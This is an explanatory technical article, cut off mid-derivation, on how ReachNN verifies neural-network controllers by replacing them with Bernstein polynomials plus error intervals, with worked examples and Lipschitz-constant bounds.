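# Bernstein polynomial approximation of neural network controllers with error bounds

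## Why replace a neural network controller with a polynomial?

Bernstein polynomial approximation is a technique for proving that a machine controlled by a neural network behaves safely. A trained network is a long chain of matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions, which is hard to reason about mathematically. Over a small range of inputs, the technique replaces the network with a polynomial and an interval wide enough to cover the polynomial's error. Existing software for analysing differential equations handles polynomials well and can use this replacement to complete the safety analysis. Huang, Fan and colleagues proposed the approach in *ReachNN* (2019), and the same group released a faster tool, ReachNN*, in 2020.

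Neural networks now act as controllers in areas including aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026, *Closing the Loop*). Training makes such a controller behave well in the situations it met during training, but gives no guarantee about others. A typical test problem comes from the annual friendly competition between verification tools described in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026). A small network controls a car's acceleration every tenth of a second, and the car ahead, somewhere between 79 and 100 metres away, suddenly slows down. The problem is to determine whether the network keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds, wherever in that range the lead car started.

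### The loop and the question

A neural network controlled system has two parts, a plant and a controller. The plant is the physical process, such as a car, a pendulum or a drone. Its state x is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that describes the plant at a given instant. The differential equation x' = f(x, u) gives the rate at which the state changes under a control input u. The controller κ is the neural network, treated as a function from state to control input.

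At the start of each fixed-length control step, the network receives the current state x and computes u = κ(x). The plant then evolves under that constant u until the next step begins. Engineers call this sample-and-hold. The control stays the same during a step however far the state moves, so a proof has to cover the motion between samples as well as the samples themselves.

Fan, Huang and colleagues (2020), who built ReachNN*, ask whether a system will, from every state in an initial set, reach a target set within a given time while staying out of an unsafe set. They call this the reach-avoid problem. It is hard because an initial set such as "speed between 30 and 30.2" contains infinitely many states, and each simulation starts from only one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) point out in *POLAR-Express* that simulating a sample of starting states cannot establish that no trajectory hits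 an obstacle, because an unsafe one may start between the samples.

### Reachable sets, flowpipes and Taylor models

Verification tools therefore follow whole sets of states forward in time. The reachable set at time t contains every state the system can be in at t if it starts in the initial set. If the reachable set at some time lies entirely inside the target, and no reachable set up to then touches the unsafe region, the answer to the reach-avoid question is yes.

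These sets can't be computed exactly in general, because reachability is undecidable for most nonlinear systems, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Huang and colleagues note that adding a neural network does not make it easier. Tools instead compute an overapproximation, a set that is certain to contain the true one but may be larger. If the overapproximation fits inside the target, so does the true set. If it overlaps the unsafe region, the overlap may consist entirely of states that the system never visits. Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* that a "proven" verdict is therefore trustworthy, while "unknown" carries no information, since tools return it both for unsafe systems and for safe systems with loose overapproximations. Most of the effort in this field goes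 into making the overapproximations tight enough to avoid "unknown".

A flowpipe is an overapproximation that covers a short interval of time rather than a single instant. Consecutive flowpipes together cover the whole period of interest, including the motion within each control step.

ReachNN represents its flowpipes as Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial p together with an interval I, and it encloses a function f on a domain if f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in that domain. For instance, x − x³/6 with the interval [−0.0003, 0.0003] encloses sin x for x between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding the polynomials and intervals of Taylor models for f and g gives a Taylor model for f + g. Multiplication and integration also work, with somewhat more bookkeeping, so a program can propagate a Taylor model through a differential equation. Despite the name, any polynomial approximation will work if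 the interval covers its error, as Wang and colleagues note. Huang and colleagues depend on this freedom because a Taylor expansion requires derivatives, and networks built from the ReLU function, max(0, z), have kinks where the derivative does not exist.

### How ReachNN steps forward

ReachNN repeats the same cycle at each control step i. It starts with a set X_i that contains every possible state at the beginning of the step, where X_0 is the initial set.

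1. Draw a box around X_i, that is, one interval for each state variable.
2. On that box, build a polynomial P that approximates the controller, and find a number ε that bounds the error of P.
3. Feed X_i, in its Taylor model form, into P(x) + [−ε, ε]. The result is a Taylor model of the control input.
4. Hand X_i and the control to Flow*, an existing program that computes flowpipes for nonlinear differential equations. Flow* integrates the plant over the step and returns a series of flowpipes.
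5. Evaluate the last flowpipe at the end of the step. This gives X_{i+1}, and the cycle repeats.

The box in step 1 only defines where P has to be accurate. Step 3 returns to the tighter, curved set X_i, so the corners of the box outside X_i affect the control only through ε. The novelty of ReachNN is in step 2. Steps 4 and 5 use established methods, and an earlier tool, Sherlock, already ran the same cycle.

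Everything after step 2 relies on one requirement, the containment condition:

κ(x) ∈ P(x) + [−ε, ε] for every x in the box.

The single ReLU neuron κ(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), with both inputs between 0 and 1, illustrates the condition. Its output is zero where x1 + x2 ≤ 1 and rises to 1 at (1, 1). The linear polynomial P = (x1 + x2)/2 − 1/4 approximates κ with a maximum error of 1/4, reached at (0, 0), at (1, 1) and along the line x1 + x2 = 1. P therefore meets the condition for ε = 1/4 but not for ε = 0.2.

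The containment condition lets us prove by induction that each X_i contains every state the real system can be in when step i begins. This holds for X_0, which is the initial set itself. Suppose it holds for X_i, and let x be any state the real system can be in when step i begins. The network outputs κ(x), which lies in P(x) + [−ε, ε] by the containment condition. Flow* encloses the motion from every state in X_i under every control that the Taylor model allows, so X_{i+1} contains the state the real system reaches from x. Xie and Alanwar give the same induction for a general discrete-time system, and Huang and colleagues state the result as a theorem that assumes Flow* encloses the plant's solutions and the containment condition holds at every step.

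The containment premise requires ε to be large enough at every point of every box. If ε is larger than necessary, the enclosures can grow until the tool returns "unknown", which is harmless. If ε is too small at even one point, a real trajectory can leave the flowpipes, and later enclosures may no longer contain the real system's state. The tool could still report success, and nothing in its output would reveal the error.

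The words "for every x in the box" also mean that no finite amount of evaluating κ and P settles the matter without some further fact about how κ behaves between the evaluated points. ReachNN gets that fact from a Lipschitz constant: a number L such that

|κ(x) − κ(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in the box,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the ordinary distance between the two inputs. For the one-neuron controller L = √2, about 1.41. Raising both inputs by 0.1 on the active side of the diagonal moves the input a distance of 0.141 and the output by 0.2, and no other direction is steeper. So if the output at some point is 0.3, then anywhere within a distance of 0.01 it lies between 0.286 and 0.314, and one evaluation has said something about a whole neighbourhood. Feedforward networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units all have a Lipschitz constant. A controller that jumps from −1 to 1 at some threshold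 has none, and the method does not apply to it.

### Why an interval of outputs is not enough

An easier way to enclose a controller is to compute its smallest and largest output over the box and give Flow* that interval. This is the containment condition with a constant for P. For the one-neuron controller, the best constant is 1/2, with ε = 1/2, twice the error of the linear polynomial. The method is attractive because ready-made tools can compute a network's output range, and their correctness carries over to the combination with Flow*. Its main drawback, more than the larger ε, is that an output interval discards the link between each state and the control that the network computes for it.

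Suppose the plant is x' = u, so the control sets the speed, and the controller is κ(x) = −x, which pushes the state towards zero. Each control step lasts half a second, and the initial state can be anywhere in [−1, 1]. A state x moves to x + 0.5·(−x) = 0.5x after one step, so the true reachable set shrinks to [−0.5, 0.5]. An analysis that uses only the controller's output interval, [−1, 1], has to allow for the state 1 occurring together with the control +1, a combination the controller never produces, so its enclosure after one step is [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten such steps the enclosure is about ±58, while the true set is about ±0.001.

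With the polynomial P(x) = −x and an error bound of ε = 0.01, the next state is within 0.005 of 0.5x, so the enclosure is [−0.505, 0.505]. After ten steps, it shrinks to about [−0.011, 0.011]. The polynomial keeps the feedback that stabilises the system, and only the approximation error, at most ε, acts as an uncontrolled disturbance.

Real examples follow the same pattern. Huang and colleagues start with the plant

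x1' = x2, x2' = u·x2² − x1,

and a controller with two hidden layers of twenty neurons, mixing ReLU and tanh units. The control step is 0.2 seconds. The system starts with x1 in [0.8, 0.9] and x2 in [0.5, 0.6], and the goal is to have x1 in [0, 0.2] and x2 in [0.05, 0.3]. Uncertainty about u enters the second equation through the factor x2², which is about 0.3 at the start, so a control interval of width 1 would add roughly 0.06 to the spread of x2 in a single step, against an initial spread of 0.1. With interval enclosures of the controller, the flowpipes grew out of control and exceeded the tolerance within 25 steps. With polynomial enclosures they stayed close to the bundle of 100 simulated trajectories that the researchers plotted for comparison, and after 35 steps, or seven seconds, the whole enclosure lay inside the goal. That is a proof for every start in the initial box.

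This comparison covers only one system and a weak baseline, since the interval method was the only existing competitor that could handle a mixed network. But *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference* (Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) had found much the same on a different plant, a cart with a rotating weight and four state variables. Their output-range analysis broke down after two control steps, even though each side of the initial box was only 0.01 wide, while their polynomial version completed all 20. Newer tools still face the problem. Akinwande and colleagues report that their fast default mode, which passes a plain box from one step to the next, may fail to certify difficult specifications because it discards these correlations, and they keep a slower mode that retains them.

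A polynomial enclosure does not always succeed. When Fan and colleagues kept the plant, type of controller and goal the same but added a region to avoid, the result with the original network was "unknown".

### What the tools of 2019 could not do

By 2019, two tools already tracked how the control input depends on the state, each for its own family of networks, so the case for polynomials predates ReachNN.

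Sherlock, the tool that Dutta and colleagues extended, handled ReLU networks. It fitted a polynomial to sampled inputs and outputs by regression, then rigorously bounded the error. To do this, it approximated the polynomial with a piecewise linear function to within a known tolerance. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, so the largest gap between the network and this function can be found by solving a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation problem with some whole-number variables, for which good solvers exist. The final error bound ε is the sum of the gap and the tolerance. Dutta and colleagues wrote that the approach extends to other units through piecewise linear approximation, but their tool and tests covered only ReLU.

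*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) verifies the closed loop by translating the network into additional differential equations alongside those of the plant. Network verifiers of the time could not handle the closed loop because they worked with linear constraints and most plants are nonlinear. The translation relies on a property of the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The function g(t) = σ(t·z) starts at 1/2 when t = 0, satisfies g' = z·g·(1 − g), and reaches σ(z) when t = 1, so solving this equation over one unit of artificial time computes the neuron's output. A network with L layers of N neurons becomes a hybrid system, a set of differential equations that switches between modes, with L + 1 modes and 2N variables. *Verisig* combines this system with the plant and passes it to a standard solver such as Flow*. The translation is exact, so the network itself needs no approximating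 polynomial. It works in much the same way for tanh, but not for ReLU, which has a kink and satisfies no such smooth equation. Huang and colleagues add that the resulting hybrid system can become prohibitively large.

That left out any controller mixing the two kinds of unit, which Huang and colleagues describe as common in practice. They wanted a method that needs only a Lipschitz constant and the ability to evaluate the network. Bernstein polynomials suit this because building one takes only the controller's values on a grid, and with a high enough degree it approximates any continuous function as closely as desired. But the error bounds that ReachNN derives from the Lipschitz constant tend to be conservative and slow to compute, because the constant only limits how steep the network can be, whereas Sherlock's solver uses the network's exact piecewise linear form.

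## How is the Bernstein polynomial of a controller built?

To build P, ReachNN evaluates the network at the points of a regular grid on the box and blends those values into one polynomial. Sergei Bernstein published the blending formula in *Démonstration du théorème de Weierstrass fondée sur le calcul des probabilités* (1912). Karl Weierstrass had proved in 1885 that, for any continuous function on an interval, there exists a polynomial as close to it as desired. Bernstein's proof gave such polynomials explicitly, as Farouki (2013) explains in *The Bernstein polynomial basis*.

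### One input

For a function f on the interval from 0 to 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ f(k/d) · C(d, k) · x^k · (1 − x)^(d−k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, d,

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of d. The function enters only through its d + 1 values on the grid 0, 1/d, 2/d, …, 1. The rest of each term is a weight that depends on x.

These weights are probabilities. Toss d coins, each of which lands heads with probability x. The chance of exactly k heads is C(d, k) · x^k · (1 − x)^(d−k), so B(x) is the average result of a small game: toss the coins, count the heads, and look up f at the fraction of heads. That fraction is usually close to x, so the average draws mostly on grid points near x. The textbook chapter *Bernstein Polynomials* takes d = 8 and x = 0.4 as its example. In per cent, the weights are:

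| Grid point | 0 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (%) | 1.7 | 9.0 | 20.9 | 27.9 | 23.2 | 12.4 | 4.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Averaging rounds off the kink in the ReLU f(x) = max(0, x − 0.5). At x = 0.4 the function is zero, but the four grid points beyond 0.5 contribute positive values to the average, so B(0.4) is about 0.029.

The fraction of heads has a standard deviation of √(x(1 − x)/d), about 0.17 in this example. Halving this spread takes four times the degree, so the approximation improves slowly as the degree rises. According to Farouki, Bernstein polynomials found little practical use in their first fifty years. In the 1960s, Paul de Casteljau at Citroën and Pierre Bézier at Renault began using equivalent formulas to design car bodies, where a well-behaved shape matters more than a close fit to a given function.

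### Several inputs and an arbitrary box

A controller with m inputs needs a separate set of coins for each input: d_1 coins with heads probability x_1, d_2 coins with heads probability x_2, and so on. The numbers of heads k_1, …, k_m pick out one point of an m-dimensional grid. The tosses are independent, so the weights multiply:

B(x) = Σ f(k_1/d_1, …, k_m/d_m) · Π C(d_j, k_j) · x_j^(k_j) · (1 − x_j)^(d_j − k_j),

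where the sum runs over every grid point and the product over the inputs j = 1, …, m. Heitzinger (2003), in *Multivariate Bernstein Polynomials*, describes the two-input case as approximating in the first variable and then in the second.

This formula works on the unit cube, where every input lies between 0 and 1. A real input box has intervals [l_j, u_j] of width w_j = u_j − l_j, so ReachNN first rescales each input to

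t_j = (x_j − l_j)/w_j,

which runs from 0 to 1 as x_j crosses its interval. It then applies the formula to the controller as a function of t. In the original coordinates, the grid point with index k_j lies at l_j + (k_j/d_j)·w_j. Since t_j is linear in x_j, the result P is still a polynomial in x with the same degrees.

For their controller with ReLU and tanh units, Huang and colleagues used degree (3, 3). In the first control step, the grid has x1 at 0.8, 0.833, 0.867 and 0.9, and x2 at 0.5, 0.533, 0.567 and 0.6, which requires 16 network evaluations. In general, a polynomial of degree (d_1, d_2, …, d_m) requires (d_1 + 1)(d_2 + 1)…(d_m + 1) evaluations, for example 27 for degree (2, 2, 2). This number grows fast with the number of inputs, but for two to four inputs at these degrees, building the polynomial takes little compute, and nearly all of the network evaluations are used to bound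 the error.

### What the averaging guarantees

At a corner of the box each t_j is 0 or 1, so every coin is certain to land one way and the average includes only the corner's own value. P therefore equals the controller at every corner, but it generally differs from the controller at the other grid points. For f(x) = x² and d = 2, the average at x = 0.5 is ¼·0 + ½·0.25 + ¼·1 = 0.375, while f(0.5) = 0.25. According to *Bernstein Polynomials*, polynomials that pass through all the grid values on equally spaced points fail to converge for some continuous functions.

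The expected fraction of heads is x. If f is affine, with f(x) = a + bx, then the expected value of f at that fraction is also a + bx, and the same argument works input by input in higher dimensions. Bernstein polynomials therefore reproduce affine functions exactly, even at degree (1, …, 1). A ReLU network is affine on each of many regions, so P equals the controller on the box when the whole box lies inside one region. Huang and colleagues sampled the approximation error of three controllers on a box 0.2 wide in both inputs, and found about 10⁻¹² for the ReLU network and 10⁻⁴ for the sigmoid and tanh networks. An error of 10⁻¹² is close to computer rounding error, so that box probably lay inside a single affine region.

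Bernstein approximation changes any polynomial of degree two or higher. For example, the Bernstein polynomial of x² is x² + x(1 − x)/d, where the extra term is the variance of the fraction of heads. Even a quadratic controller would therefore have a positive ε at every degree d. When f is convex, meaning that it curves upwards like x² or the ReLU, its Bernstein polynomial lies on or above it, because the average of a convex function is never less than its value at the average point.

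The weights are never negative and always add up to 1, so P lies between the smallest and largest grid values everywhere on the box. If the network's output is limited to between −1 and 1, P also stays within those limits on the box.

The formula uses no derivatives, so it can be applied to networks with ReLU kinks. It can even be applied to a function with a jump, but according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Bernstein polynomials*, the polynomials converge at the jump to the midpoint of the values on the two sides. An error of about half the jump therefore remains there at any degree.

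### The one-neuron controller

For κ(x1, x2) = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) on the unit square, degree (1, 1) uses only the four corners. The controller's values are 0 at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 1 at (1, 1). The weight of the last corner is x1·x2, so

P = x1·x2.

The largest error can be found by hand. Where x1 + x2 ≤ 1 the controller is zero and the error is x1·x2. For a fixed sum, this product is largest when the two inputs are equal, so it reaches at most 1/4, at (0.5, 0.5). Where x1 + x2 ≥ 1 the error is

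x1·x2 − (x1 + x2 − 1) = (1 − x1)(1 − x2),

which has the same maximum at the same point. The largest error is therefore exactly 0.25, at (0.5, 0.5) and nowhere else. On all four edges of the square the error is zero, because the controller is affine along each edge.

Degree (2, 2) uses a 3 × 3 grid with coordinates 0, 0.5 and 1. The controller is non-zero at only three of the nine points: 0.5 at (1, 0.5), 0.5 at (0.5, 1) and 1 at (1, 1). With two coins, the weight of the coordinate 1 is x² and the weight of 0.5 is 2x(1 − x). Adding the three terms gives

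P = 0.5·x1²·2x2(1 − x2) + 0.5·2x1(1 − x1)·x2² + x1²·x2²
= x1²·x2 + x1·x2² − x1²·x2²
= x1·x2·(x1 + x2 − x1·x2).

At (0.5, 0.5) this is 0.1875, which is again the largest error on the square.

Since this controller is convex, P lies on or above it everywhere, by the averaging argument. For degree (1, 1), the difference κ − P ranges from −0.25 to 0, but the symmetric interval [−ε, ε] also includes errors up to +0.25, which never occur. Using x1·x2 − 1/8 instead would reduce ε to 1/8. A whole network is rarely convex on its input box, so ReachNN cannot assume that the error is one-sided. A single ReLU unit is always convex, however, and POLAR-Express uses this by approximating each unit separately. When the unit's input range includes zero, the gap between the unit and its Bernstein polynomial p is largest at the kink, so the maximum error is exactly p(0).

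### From the polynomial to Flow*

Flow* works with polynomials written as sums of ordinary powers, so ReachNN has to multiply out the Bernstein form. Fan and colleagues write that the generator in ReachNN* stores the result as a list of exponents and coefficients. For the degree (2, 2) polynomial above, the list has three entries: exponents (2, 1) and (1, 2), each with coefficient 1, and exponents (2, 2) with coefficient −1.

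Multiplying out the Bernstein form into ordinary powers of x loses some numerical accuracy. On the interval [0.8, 0.9], the weight t³ becomes 1000x³ − 2400x² + 1920x − 512, whose terms are in the hundreds and thousands but nearly cancel to give a number between 0 and 1. Farouki proves that values computed from the Bernstein form are never more sensitive to errors in the coefficients than values computed from ordinary powers. The difference can be very large at high degree, and the root at 0.5 of a standard test polynomial of degree 20 is about 700,000 times more sensitive in the ordinary form. ReachNN's experiments stayed at degree three or below in each input, where standard double-precision arithmetic has more digits than needed.

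The box also has to fit the flowpipe. Suppose the set X_i of possible states is x1 = x2 = 0.5 + 0.1s, where s runs from −1 to 1 and labels the starting states. This set is a slanted line segment, while the Bernstein formula needs a product of intervals, so ReachNN takes a box that encloses it, here [0.4, 0.6] × [0.4, 0.6]. The controller is 0.2 at the corner (0.6, 0.6) and zero at the other three. With degree (1, 1),

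P = 0.2·t1·t2 = 5(x1 − 0.4)(x2 − 0.4).

On this box the controller is a copy of the original at one fifth of the scale, so the largest error is also one fifth as large, 0.05. Substituting the state into P gives the control input as a Taylor model in s:

u ∈ 0.05(1 + s)² + [−0.05, 0.05].

Flow* thus receives the control as a function of the same s that labels the state, so the next flowpipe keeps the link between state and control.

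The box can be any box that contains X_i, since a condition that holds on the whole box also holds on any part of it. A larger box only makes ε larger. If the box misses part of X_i, the proof fails, because some weights are negative outside the box and P is no longer an average there. For example, the polynomial x1·x2, built for the unit square, gives 0 at the point (2, 0), where the controller's output is 1. That error is four times the largest error inside the square. The box must therefore also cover the interval part of the flowpipe. If x1 were 0.5 + 0.1s + [−0.01, 0.01], the box's side along x1 would have to run from 0.39 to 0.61.

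Huang and colleagues state the construction for a controller with one output. A controller with several outputs, such as steering and acceleration, needs one polynomial and one ε for each output. The polynomials can share one grid, because running the network once at a grid point returns every output. The separate error intervals let each output deviate independently, so the enclosure can include combinations of steering and acceleration that the network never produces.

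### Taylor expansion as an alternative

A Taylor expansion of the controller at one point, the obvious alternative, fails at the kinks of a ReLU network. For smooth networks, Taylor's theorem bounds the error whenever one can bound the next derivative, and the derivatives of sigmoid and tanh units are bounded, so Huang and colleagues go too far in saying that the error has no theoretical upper bound. For ReLU networks, the expansion can mislead even away from a kink, because it only uses information from close to its centre. For example, the one-neuron controller is flat around (0.4, 0.4), so its Taylor polynomial there is 0 at every order, and the error at (1, 1) is 1. The Bernstein polynomial of degree (1, 1) uses values from all four corners, and its error is never more than 0.25.

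### Sherlock's regression polynomial

Sherlock, the ReLU-only tool of Dutta and colleagues, chooses its polynomial by least squares. It runs the network on sample points from the box and starts from a polynomial containing every product of inputs up to a chosen total degree. It then picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors at the samples. Large coefficients slow down the later error computation, so the tool can penalise them. Alternatively, it can fit a linear polynomial first and add quadratic terms only to correct the remaining error.

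For the cart with a rotating weight, on a box 0.1 wide in each of its four states, the fitted polynomial was

0.62 + 1.01x1 + 0.54x2 − 0.69x3 − 2.1x4,

plus ten quadratic terms with coefficients below 0.001. Its error bound was 0.0178. This polynomial has 15 coefficients, whereas a Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 in each of four inputs blends 81 grid values.

Regression can also fit more closely. With dense, evenly spread samples, the best quadratic for the one-neuron controller is

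2/15 − 0.6(x1 + x2) + 0.5(x1² + x2²) + 1.2·x1·x2.

The regression polynomial's largest error is 2/15, about 0.133, compared with 0.1875 for the Bernstein polynomial of degree (2, 2), which has higher-order terms. But the regression polynomial lacks the guarantees that averaging gives the Bernstein polynomial. At (1, 1) it gives 1.133, although the controller's output never exceeds 1.

Sherlock bounds the error of its polynomial p in two stages. The first replaces p with flat pieces. The tool picks a point in the box and takes the tangent plane to p there. It then enlarges a small region around the point, one side at a time, as long as an interval calculation shows that the plane stays within a set tolerance of p. It removes this region and repeats the process until the regions cover the whole box. With quadratic polynomials, no control step in the ten benchmarks of Dutta and colleagues needed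 more than 156 pieces. When there are many inputs, the tool keeps the number of pieces manageable by splitting p into a sum of polynomials in two or three variables each and treating them separately.

The second stage finds the largest and smallest difference between the network and the flat pieces. Each ReLU unit gets a variable v that is either 0 or 1. For the one-neuron controller with z = x1 + x2 − 1 and output y, the constraints

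y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ v, y ≤ z + 1 − v

force y = z when v = 1 and y = 0 when v = 0, which is exactly the ReLU. Further 0/1 variables select the flat piece that applies at each input. A mixed integer solver, helped by a local gradient search, then optimises the difference over the whole box, and adding the tolerance from the first stage completes the error bound. The number of possible on/off patterns doubles with every ReLU unit, so the search can be expensive. On one benchmark with a network of 500 neurons, it took 93% of the total time of 57 seconds.

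This encoding is exact only because a ReLU unit consists of two linear pieces, so it is not exact for sigmoid or tanh units, which have no linear pieces. Without the solver, regression gives a polynomial that fits well but has no proven error bound. A Bernstein polynomial's error can be bounded using only the Lipschitz constant, the degrees and the box widths, without comparing the polynomial with the network at any point.

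## How is the approximation error bounded?

ReachNN needs a number ε that meets the containment condition on the whole input box, and Huang and colleagues derive two. The a priori bound, called T-error, is available before the polynomial is built. The sampled bound, called S-error, is computed by comparing the polynomial with the network at the centres of a grid of cells. S-error takes far more computation but is usually much smaller.

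Both bounds grow with the Lipschitz constant L. Any L at least as large as the network's true Lipschitz constant on the box is valid, but an overestimate makes ε larger than necessary. An underestimate can make ε too small, which invalidates the proof.

### Computing L layer by layer

Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies the activation function to every entry of the result. Multiplying by W stretches the distance between two inputs by at most the norm ‖W‖, the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector. For example, the one-neuron controller has the single row (1, 1), whose norm is √2. The activation function then stretches each entry by at most its steepest slope, which is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh and ReLU. A sigmoid layer therefore has Lipschitz constant ‖W‖/4, and a tanh or ReLU layer has ‖W‖. The product of the layers' constants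 is a Lipschitz constant for the network. For example, if one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 2, together they stretch them by at most 6.

These constants hold for every possible input, but ReachNN only needs one that holds on a small box of inputs. Its algorithm uses the fact that many neurons never reach the steep part of their activation function in such a box.

1. Set L = 1 and take the input box as the set of possible inputs to the first layer.
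2. For each neuron in the layer, compute an interval that contains its value z before activation, for every input in the current box.
3. Bound the slope of the activation function on each of these intervals.
4. Combine the slopes with the norm of W to get the layer's constant, and multiply L by it.
5. Apply the activation function to the intervals. The results form the input box of the next layer, and the algorithm returns to step 2.

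The sigmoid's slope is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is largest at z = 0 and decreases on both sides. If a neuron's interval contains zero, its slope is bounded by 1/4. Otherwise the bound is the slope at the end of the interval nearer to zero. For example, a neuron with z between 1 and 3 has slope at most 0.197. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which is at most 0.42 on the same interval, compared with its global maximum of 1. ReachNN multiplies ‖W‖ by the largest slope among all the neurons in the layer, so if any neuron's interval contains zero, the whole layer gets the global slope bound.

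For ReLU layers, the algorithm checks the input interval of each neuron. If the interval lies below zero, the neuron always outputs zero, so ReachNN deletes its row from W before taking the norm. For the one-neuron controller on the unit square, z = x1 + x2 − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, so the row stays and L = √2, which is exact. On the smaller box where both inputs lie between 0 and 0.4, z is at most −0.2, so the row is deleted and the algorithm correctly returns L = 0.

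### How loose the product is

Multiplying norms can overestimate L badly. For example, a network with one input x that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs zero, so its true Lipschitz constant is 0. Its first layer has two identical neurons, and its matrix is a column of two ones with norm √2. The output layer's row (1, −1) also has norm √2, so the product is 2. The interval step doesn't lower this bound if the box contains any positive x.

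The error arises because the first layer always changes its two outputs by the same amount, while the second layer responds only to the difference between them. Each norm measures the most its layer can stretch any input, but here the first layer's output direction is perpendicular to the direction the second layer stretches most. Multiplying the two matrices before taking the norm would give the right answer, 1·1 − 1·1 = 0. This doesn't work in a real network because the activation functions between the matrices have slopes that vary with the input.

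Trained networks show a milder version of the same problem. Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, computed exact constants for small ReLU networks and compared them with the plain product of norms, both over all possible inputs:

| Network | Product of norms | Exact constant | Ratio | Time for the exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the absolute value of x (mean of 20) | 3.12 | 1.15 | 2.7 | 0.03 s |
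| 9 inputs, hidden layers of 16 and 16 | 14.27 | 11.21 | 1.3 | 21 s |
| 11 inputs, hidden layers of 12 and 12 | 5.86 | 1.74 | 3.4 | 37 s |
| 13 inputs, hidden layers of 20, 16 and 8 | 30,848 | 10,802 | 2.9 | 11 hours |

Most controllers in ReachNN's experiments are about this size, so a reasonable guess is that L is two or three times too large for them, perhaps less where the interval step helps. If L is three times too large, so is the a priori bound. The sampled bound then needs a grid three times finer in every input, which means nine times as many network evaluations for two inputs.

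The looseness multiplies with depth. In *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) tested a randomly generated network with 30 layers of 128 neurons. The product of norms was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the network's slope at the centre of the test region was 0.0015.

### Exact constants and better local bounds

*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proves that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese and colleagues, 2025) shows that with two hidden layers, it is NP-hard even to approximate the constant within any fixed factor. It also shows that, under a standard assumption, the time needed to compute the constant exactly for one hidden layer must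 grow like the network's size raised to a power that increases with the number of inputs.

*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) shows that approximating the Lipschitz constant to within about 5% is NP-hard for deep networks, even those with a single input. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) extends the hardness to networks that are convex because their output weights are all positive.

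These results all describe the worst case as networks grow, and they matter less for a small controller. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 ReLU neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line, and 20 lines divide the plane into at most 211 regions. The network is affine on each region, so a program can list all the slopes and take the largest.

Exact methods for deeper ReLU networks do this search without having to visit every region. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, used a mixed integer program, much as Sherlock does for its error bound. Splittgerber's method, which extends an earlier one from ReLU to any piecewise linear network, splits the input region instead. For each part it computes an upper bound on the slope, using intervals for the neurons that can still switch. It then divides the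 part with the largest upper bound according to the state of one such neuron. Once no neuron can switch, the slope on that part is known exactly, and the method discards every other part whose upper bound is smaller. Stopping early still gives a valid upper bound on L.

Computing the Lipschitz constant is much faster over smaller regions. For a network with 11 inputs and two hidden layers of 24 piecewise linear units, Splittgerber obtained a constant of 4.23 over all inputs in about six minutes. On a box 0.2 wide in every input, the constant was 3.32 and the computation took 5.1 seconds. This is encouraging for ReachNN, whose boxes are often this small. However, the computation over all inputs for a ReLU network of the same shape had not finished after 12 hours, and the method does not apply to sigmoid or tanh units.

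Upper bounds that are tighter than the product, though not exact, are available for all the usual activation functions. Like ReachNN, Xu and Sivaranjani go through the network one layer at a time and bound each neuron's slope on the input region. ReachNN passes a single number L from layer to layer, whereas they pass a matrix that records how far the layers so far can stretch the input in each direction. For the network max(0, x) − max(0, x), such a matrix can at least represent stretching in one direction without stretching in another. They keep a separate slope range for every neuron, so the method suits controllers that mix ReLU and tanh.

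On the 30-layer network, the Lipschitz bounds fell by many orders of magnitude as the region shrank. For small enough regions, they came close to the slope at the centre, which is the lowest value a valid bound can take. The tightest variant's bound dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25. ReachNN's boxes are close to that size, since a two-input box 0.1 wide fits in a ball of radius about 0.07, but the bounds for a controller with three or four layers have much less slack to remove. Another approach bounds the network's derivatives directly and splits the region where the bound is loose. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) describes this approach as nearly as tight as mixed integer programming while scaling to larger networks.

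Some tighter estimates of L are unsafe to use because they can fall below the true value. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, notes that CLEVER, which extrapolates from slopes at sampled inputs, gives tighter estimates but no formal certificate. The network may be steeper between the samples. Numerical problems can also make an estimate too low. LipSDP, a widely used method that bounds L by optimising over matrices, is valid in theory, but in Splittgerber's tests one variant returned 1.30 for the network whose exact constant is 1.74. To prevent such errors, Xu and Sivaranjani check each layer's solution afterwards and use a closed formula if the check fails.

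Fan and colleagues kept the original product algorithm in ReachNN*. They also added an option to retrain the controller to reduce its Lipschitz constant L, which changes the network but not the formula for the bound.

### The a priori bound

The proof uses the coin-tossing picture of the Bernstein polynomial. Fix a point x in the box and let t_j be its rescaled position in input j, between 0 and 1. The coin tosses pick out a random grid point X, and P(x) is the average of κ(X). Writing E for the average over all tosses,

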